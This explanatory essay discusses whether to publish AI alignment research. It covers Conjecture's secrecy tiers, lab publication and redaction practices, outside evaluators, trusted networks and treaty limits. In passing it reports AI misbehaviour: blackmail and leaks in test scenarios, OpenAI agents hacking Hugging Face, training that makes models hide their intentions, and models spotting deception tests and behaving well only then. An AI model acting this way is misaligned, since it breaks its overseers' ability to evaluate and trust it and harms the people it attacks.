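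Wang and colleagues also nearly published a false pattern. Among seven models, those that were better at recognising safe records on this test tended to be worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −64%. Among 18 models, the correlation was 2%. Random samples of seven from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 50% in either direction a quarter of the time. Researchers therefore need many models to learn whether safety and capability go together, and the answer may change with the next generation.

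The relationship also depends on what people mean by safety. In the same study, models with more knowledge tended to be better at completing customer service tasks (a correlation of 60%) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−44%). *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from several other benchmarks that more capable agents can be easier to attack or more likely to misbehave. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a strong model may rate worse than a weak one simply because it can help design a weapon. A safety method that also makes a model more capable could therefore improve one safety score and worsen another.

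### Uses that nobody can see

People who publish safety work often don't know what became of it. In interviews for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), developers of safety benchmarks were unsure whether anyone used their benchmarks as intended, or at all. Ideas from essays are even harder to trace. H3 entered the debate because its designers published their work and credited their sources. If a company used a paper the same way in secret, outsiders would not know, so the known cases are a minimum.

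Withheld work leaves even less evidence, because nobody can observe what AI builders would have done with it. Researchers who fear that an idea is dangerous are the least likely to publish it. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether published theory has done little apparent harm because alignment ideas are rarely useful to builders, or because researchers have been good at holding back the ones that are.

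Rare but serious leaks are also easy to miss. Suppose one alignment paper in 200 gives AI builders a major advance. There is then about a 61% chance that a hundred papers will include no such advance, in which case anyone who reviewed them would probably conclude that publishing was safe.

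## Rules that sort research by who may see it

Past papers are a poor guide to whether the next one is safe to publish, so some organisations try to limit the damage from a wrong guess. They choose who may see each idea, rather than just whether to publish or hide it. In July 2022 Conjecture, an alignment company formed that March, published its rules for doing this, partly so that others could hold it to them.

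### Secret, private and public

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) applies only to information that could speed up AGI development. Its examples include code that trains networks faster, new techniques for doing so, and theories that lead to such techniques. Staff must also not let outsiders learn that Conjecture is using, or is even interested in, a published technique for training networks faster. Either disclosure would create what Bostrom called an attention hazard.

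Conjecture limits who knows each secret because larger groups are more likely to leak. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 21%. For a team of five, it is 77%. The calculation assumes that one person's discretion has no effect on another's. Colleagues who learn careful habits from each other would do better, but a smaller group would still be safer.

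| Level | Who may know | Who must agree before more people may know |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People on a written list, who may include outsiders | Everyone on the project, and the coordinator |
| Private | Named groups, such as Conjecture and another safety organisation | Everyone on the project, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Nobody |

Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, was the coordinator and had access to every project. He and a project's leader chose its secrecy level when it started. They considered what the project covered, where anyone had already written about it, who knew about it and who needed to. Anyone could ask for a project to start as secret, and Leahy had to agree unless he could show that the matter was too complicated to accept immediately. Any new project that could conceivably improve AI capabilities was secret by default.

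Conjecture preferred to classify whole projects, because people find it easier to keep track of one secret than of a hundred. This hid some harmless material along with the dangerous part. To compensate, each secret or private project had an access document listing who knew about it and which facts they could mention more widely. Everyone who knew the secret had to agree to these "whitelisted" facts in writing, and even then the facts became private, not public. The document was a small security risk, but without it members could not be sure whom they were allowed to talk to.

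A member who wants to bring somebody new into a secret project first asks its leader and then tells the other members. If anyone objects, the coordinator decides. The coordinator can also refuse when nobody objects, but should do so only when he knows something the others don't.

At Conjecture, anyone unsure about an idea should ask the project's leader or the coordinator, and treat the idea as dangerous until they get an answer. The company makes one exception, because staff could otherwise hardly discuss anything. They can discuss an idea without treating it as secret if it would help alignment and has only a very small chance of improving capabilities.

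Conjecture dismisses anyone who leaks on purpose, including senior managers, but is lenient about mistakes so that people will report them. It also worried about the strain of secrecy on its staff, many of whom were young immigrants who socialised mainly with their colleagues. It suggested not assigning anyone solely to secret projects, and perhaps giving each secret team a confidant who knows the outline of the work but not the details. These measures are partly for security, since a lonely or frightened person is more likely to talk.

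Employees sign nondisclosure agreements that repeat the policy, but these agreements don't stop the company itself from publishing. Critics of Conjecture noted that, as far as they knew, the policy had no legal force and its leaders could change it whenever they liked. Leahy had already changed his mind about openness once, since he had earlier helped found an organisation that did all its research in public.

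### How to guard a secret, and what should be one

One reader objected that Conjecture had described a process but left out the policy. Conjecture explained how to guard secrets but, apart from giving the five examples, left project leaders and the coordinator to judge what should be secret. It had partly anticipated this objection and promised to write better guidelines for assigning levels after a few months' trial. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), a shorter version of the same rules, omits this promise, and its *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) doesn't mention any new guidelines. By then many people had praised the policy, but no other organisation had publicly adopted a similar one, and Conjecture knew of only one that had done so privately.

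Other readers thought the process would be too slow. A commenter on Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* who worked at Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, warned that outside reviewers often take months over something that should take days. The commenter suggested asking reviewers to promise a decision within a month and giving the coordinator deadlines too, such as two days to decide whether a secret project may add a collaborator. Otherwise, the commenter argued, teams would put off asking and lose months of help from people they could have consulted.

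The same commenter thought it unwise for Leahy to be the only person who knew every secret, because he would have nobody to discuss the company's whole strategy with. Giving a second person full access would solve that and only slightly increase the risk of leaks.

Unanimous agreement becomes harder to reach as a team grows. If each member independently has a 90% chance of supporting wider disclosure, three members will all agree about 73% of the time, but twelve will all agree only about 28% of the time. Another commenter considered this a flaw, because wider sharing becomes harder to approve as more people know a secret. Conjecture is also least likely to keep the secrets that the most people know.

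### One idea under these rules

Suppose a researcher on a public interpretability project at Conjecture thinks of a new way to train a model that should make its reasoning steps easier for people to follow. The researcher also expects the method to need 20% less computation, which would let a developer do 25% more training for the same money.

Conjecture's examples of what to keep secret include a technique that trains networks faster, so the researcher should not raise the idea at the next project meeting. They should take it to the project's leader or to Leahy, preferably in conversation, since Conjecture wants staff to avoid writing secrets down where they can. Leahy would probably set up a separate secret project with a few members to test whether the technique does speed up training, and the original project could stay public.

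The members might agree to whitelist the fact that they are studying readable reasoning. They could then mention it to the groups named in the access document, but not in a paper, and they could not mention the saving at all. If somebody from another organisation describes a similar idea in conversation, a member may listen but not discuss the secret work, even if the two are unlikely to meet again. Conjecture wants people to go through the process and accepts that it takes time.

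If the saving disappears in larger models, the team can ask the trusted outsiders to approve publication, and the outsiders have little reason to refuse. If the saving is real, the rules specify who votes but not how they should vote. Publishing would help careful developers check what their models are doing, but it would also let every developer train more cheaply. Keeping the method secret would protect very few people, because Conjecture had committed to not building models beyond the state of the art for its products. The outsiders would have to decide how much readability would justify giving every developer a 20% saving, and estimate how soon someone else would find the method.

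The team could try to separate the two effects by publishing only a measure of how readable a model's reasoning is. That works if the measure reveals nothing about the training method. But if training is cheaper because the reasoning is simpler, a developer who trains a model to score well on the measure might also discover how to make training cheaper.

### What the large laboratories publish

Anthropic also judges results one at a time. A reader of its *Core Views on AI Safety* asked how the company decided what to leave out of the "steady stream of safety-oriented research" described there. An Anthropic researcher replied that the company considered no area of research automatically safe to publish. The researcher said it weighed each release's expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI, and had a formal infohazard review for difficult cases.

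The reader had pointed out that Anthropic counted human feedback as safety research, yet in the spring of 2022 it had decided to use Claude, which owed some of its abilities to such training, for research instead of releasing it. If Claude was too risky to release, the reader reasoned, some research on alignment methods might be too risky to publish. The Anthropic researcher thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company regarded as safe to publish. Outsiders therefore know that Anthropic has a procedure, but not the criteria a paper must meet.

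A participant in another online discussion suggested that a company could get around this by showing its rules to an outside auditor, who would publish an opinion on whether they were good. The public would learn whether the review was serious without learning which ideas the company considered dangerous, as long as the auditor could safely give a bad report.

OpenAI's 2018 charter divided research by subject. OpenAI expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its traditional publishing, and sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. This division is easy to apply to a policy paper, but it does not settle how to treat the readable model, which fits both categories. It may also be out of date, since OpenAI issued new principles in 2026, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* (2026).

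OpenAI and Google both published less research in 2023, when there were both safety and commercial reasons to do so. Ilya Sutskever repeated his safety argument against openness and said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so widely. Google told its researchers to release papers only after the company had been able to use the findings in its products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. Google's rule was plainly commercial. Sutskever gave a safety reason, but OpenAI was also competing fiercely with Google, and an outsider cannot tell how much it would have published without that competition.

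Google DeepMind tightened its review further in 2025 to gain a strategic advantage over competitors, according to t3n's *Weniger Transparenz bei Deepmind*, which relays a Financial Times report. El Balad's *DeepMind تؤجل نشر أبحاث الذكاء الاصطناعي لمنح جوجل ميزة تنافسية* reports that researchers had to wait six months before publishing "strategic" papers on generative AI, and that several managers had to approve each paper. Some researchers left because their careers depended on publishing.

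DeepMind also reportedly blocked a paper suggesting that its Gemini model was less capable and less safe than GPT-4, and another describing weaknesses in ChatGPT, which managers feared would look like an attack on OpenAI. A source close to DeepMind denied that the company suppressed security research and said it gave other companies time to fix flaws before publishing them. But if the reports are accurate, DeepMind used the rule to withhold information that people would want for safety reasons. A rule written to prevent unsafe AI would have held back papers on how to improve Gemini and released the one on its defects.

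Laboratories now also choose who may use their models. According to Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026), Google first offered Gemini 4 Argon only to selected cybersecurity workers, and Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a few organisations. Safety was one reason, but limited access also makes it harder for competitors to copy a model. A company that misjudges a customer can withdraw access to the model, but showing a paper to the wrong reader is much harder to correct because the reader has already learned the idea.

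### When outsiders write the report

The two kinds of reason conflict when a laboratory invites outsiders to check its safety. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI agreed within days. But as late as 5 October, both companies were still asking for strict control over what evaluators published, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators might reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival.

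Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information but did not seek to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

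A new training method that makes a model better at hiding its intentions is a commercially valuable trade secret, but it is also what the public most needs to hear about. An evaluator could describe the behaviour without the method, but other laboratories would then not know whether their own training had the same effect. One measure under discussion would bar evaluators from working at two laboratories at the same time. This would protect trade secrets and might slow the spread of dangerous methods, but it would also keep evaluators from using what they learned at one laboratory to look for the same fault at another.

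OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and two safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the investigators' report. The investigators also edited its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They acknowledged being careful not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. So evaluators can hold back even when they have the final say over a report, because they depend on the company for access to the next case.

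Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to publishing Risk Reports, with redactions to protect sensitive details, such as its training methods. Those details might help a careless developer or a careful competitor, and the policy doesn't say which concern makes them sensitive.

### Sharing within a trusted group

Soares wanted a network across organisations for researchers who promised not to use shared findings to advance capabilities. In a reply to *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, one commenter listed what such a network might need: confidentiality agreements enforced by honour or by law, a central list of trusted people, agreed security levels for messages, and perhaps a forum off the public internet. The commenter knew this would make research less efficient but wanted somebody to start testing it immediately.

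Conjecture had hoped that organisations with similar policies could talk more openly, because each would know what the other was allowed to repeat. It admitted that this trust rested mostly on reputation. Anyone who leaked a secret would permanently damage their reputation, which was a serious threat in a field as small as alignment was in 2022. The threat is weaker in a larger field, especially for someone who can take a job at a company that would welcome the secret.

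Members also need a rule for when they disagree about what is dangerous. Suppose Alice tells Bob about an idea she thinks could speed up AI, but Bob considers it worthless. He may see no harm in publishing a post explaining why. If everybody did this, one person's misjudgement would be enough to release an idea, and researchers like Alice would stop confiding in anyone.

Under a proposal on LessWrong, if Bob knows an idea only because Alice told him, he would follow her judgement about whether to share it. He would be free to discuss it if he already knew it or later discovered it himself. If he would have found it within a week anyway, his obligation would last only that week. Alice could then tell Bob the idea without making it any more likely to spread.

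The proposal is hard to follow because Bob has to guess what he would have discovered without Alice. Her idea may influence his choice of research without his noticing, until he reaches the same result and believes it is his own. One critic also asked why Bob should keep quiet about Alice's work just because a third person thought it dangerous. Supporters answered that only the judgement of the person who told Bob about the work counts.

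Networks put everyone outside them at a disadvantage. *Has private AGI research made independent safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that safety researchers who cannot join a private research space led by a safety laboratory can do little useful work without taking risks. Another critic pointed out that capabilities researchers are more numerous, share their results freely and get faster feedback from experiments. If alignment researchers share new ideas with only a few well-known people, they fall further behind. A network that admits people by reputation may also miss an unknown student who could solve one of its problems.

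Laboratories sometimes publish openly to reach other laboratories. Anthropic says it discloses its safety failures partly to prompt other developers to check for the same ones, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It redacted one incident, although Claude had read the account and judged that Anthropic could publish it in some form. Failure reports are good candidates for open publication because developers can usually check for a fault without learning how to build a more capable model.

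OpenAI went further in November 2026 and released figures on its progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "common limits" on AI development, and Sam Altman hoped the disclosure would help the field agree on them, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026). Companies can hardly agree on a limit without knowing how close each is to it. But the figures could also intensify the race, the danger Bostrom saw in openness about capabilities.

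### Restrictions by law or treaty

Governments have begun to restrict who may use AI models. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, and Altman told his staff that officials would approve access customer by customer during a preview. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) called this the clearest sign yet that the United States had a licensing regime for the most advanced models. Officials could test GPT-5.6 because it was a finished product, but a similar rule for papers would have to work without such a test.

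An international halt to AI development, which MIRI wants, would probably also have to restrict some research. Suppose a treaty limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model, and published research halves the computation needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a developer who obeyed the limit could build a model that would have needed eight times the limit when the treaty began. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would eventually have to police computers that ordinary businesses own.

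A law against publishing such research would avoid the main weakness of individual withdrawal, but it would need a definition a court could apply. A ban on papers that make training cheaper would cover the invented method for readable reasoning. If the law exempted safety research, a company could publish the same method by emphasising how readable the reasoning was.

Officials could instead license some papers for approved readers, which would define a trusted network in law. They would need experts to judge the papers, but many of the best-qualified people work for the laboratories that produce them. Researchers in countries outside the treaty could still publish, so the law would work better against methods that few people can discover.

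### AI systems as readers

All these rules assume that the readers are people. But developers also train AI systems on text from the internet, so a later model may learn from a public paper on safety. This is often useful, particularly now that AI systems do some alignment research. The worry is about a few kinds of text. For example, a detailed description of a test for deception might help a model recognise the test and behave well only while it lasts.

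Researchers could ask developers to leave such texts out of their training data, or they could put the texts where automated programs cannot collect them. The request works only if every relevant developer honours it and also finds the copies, summaries and quotations on other sites. Putting the texts behind a login makes them harder for human readers to find, too. Neither step is enough for a model that can search the web, because it may find a description of the test after training.
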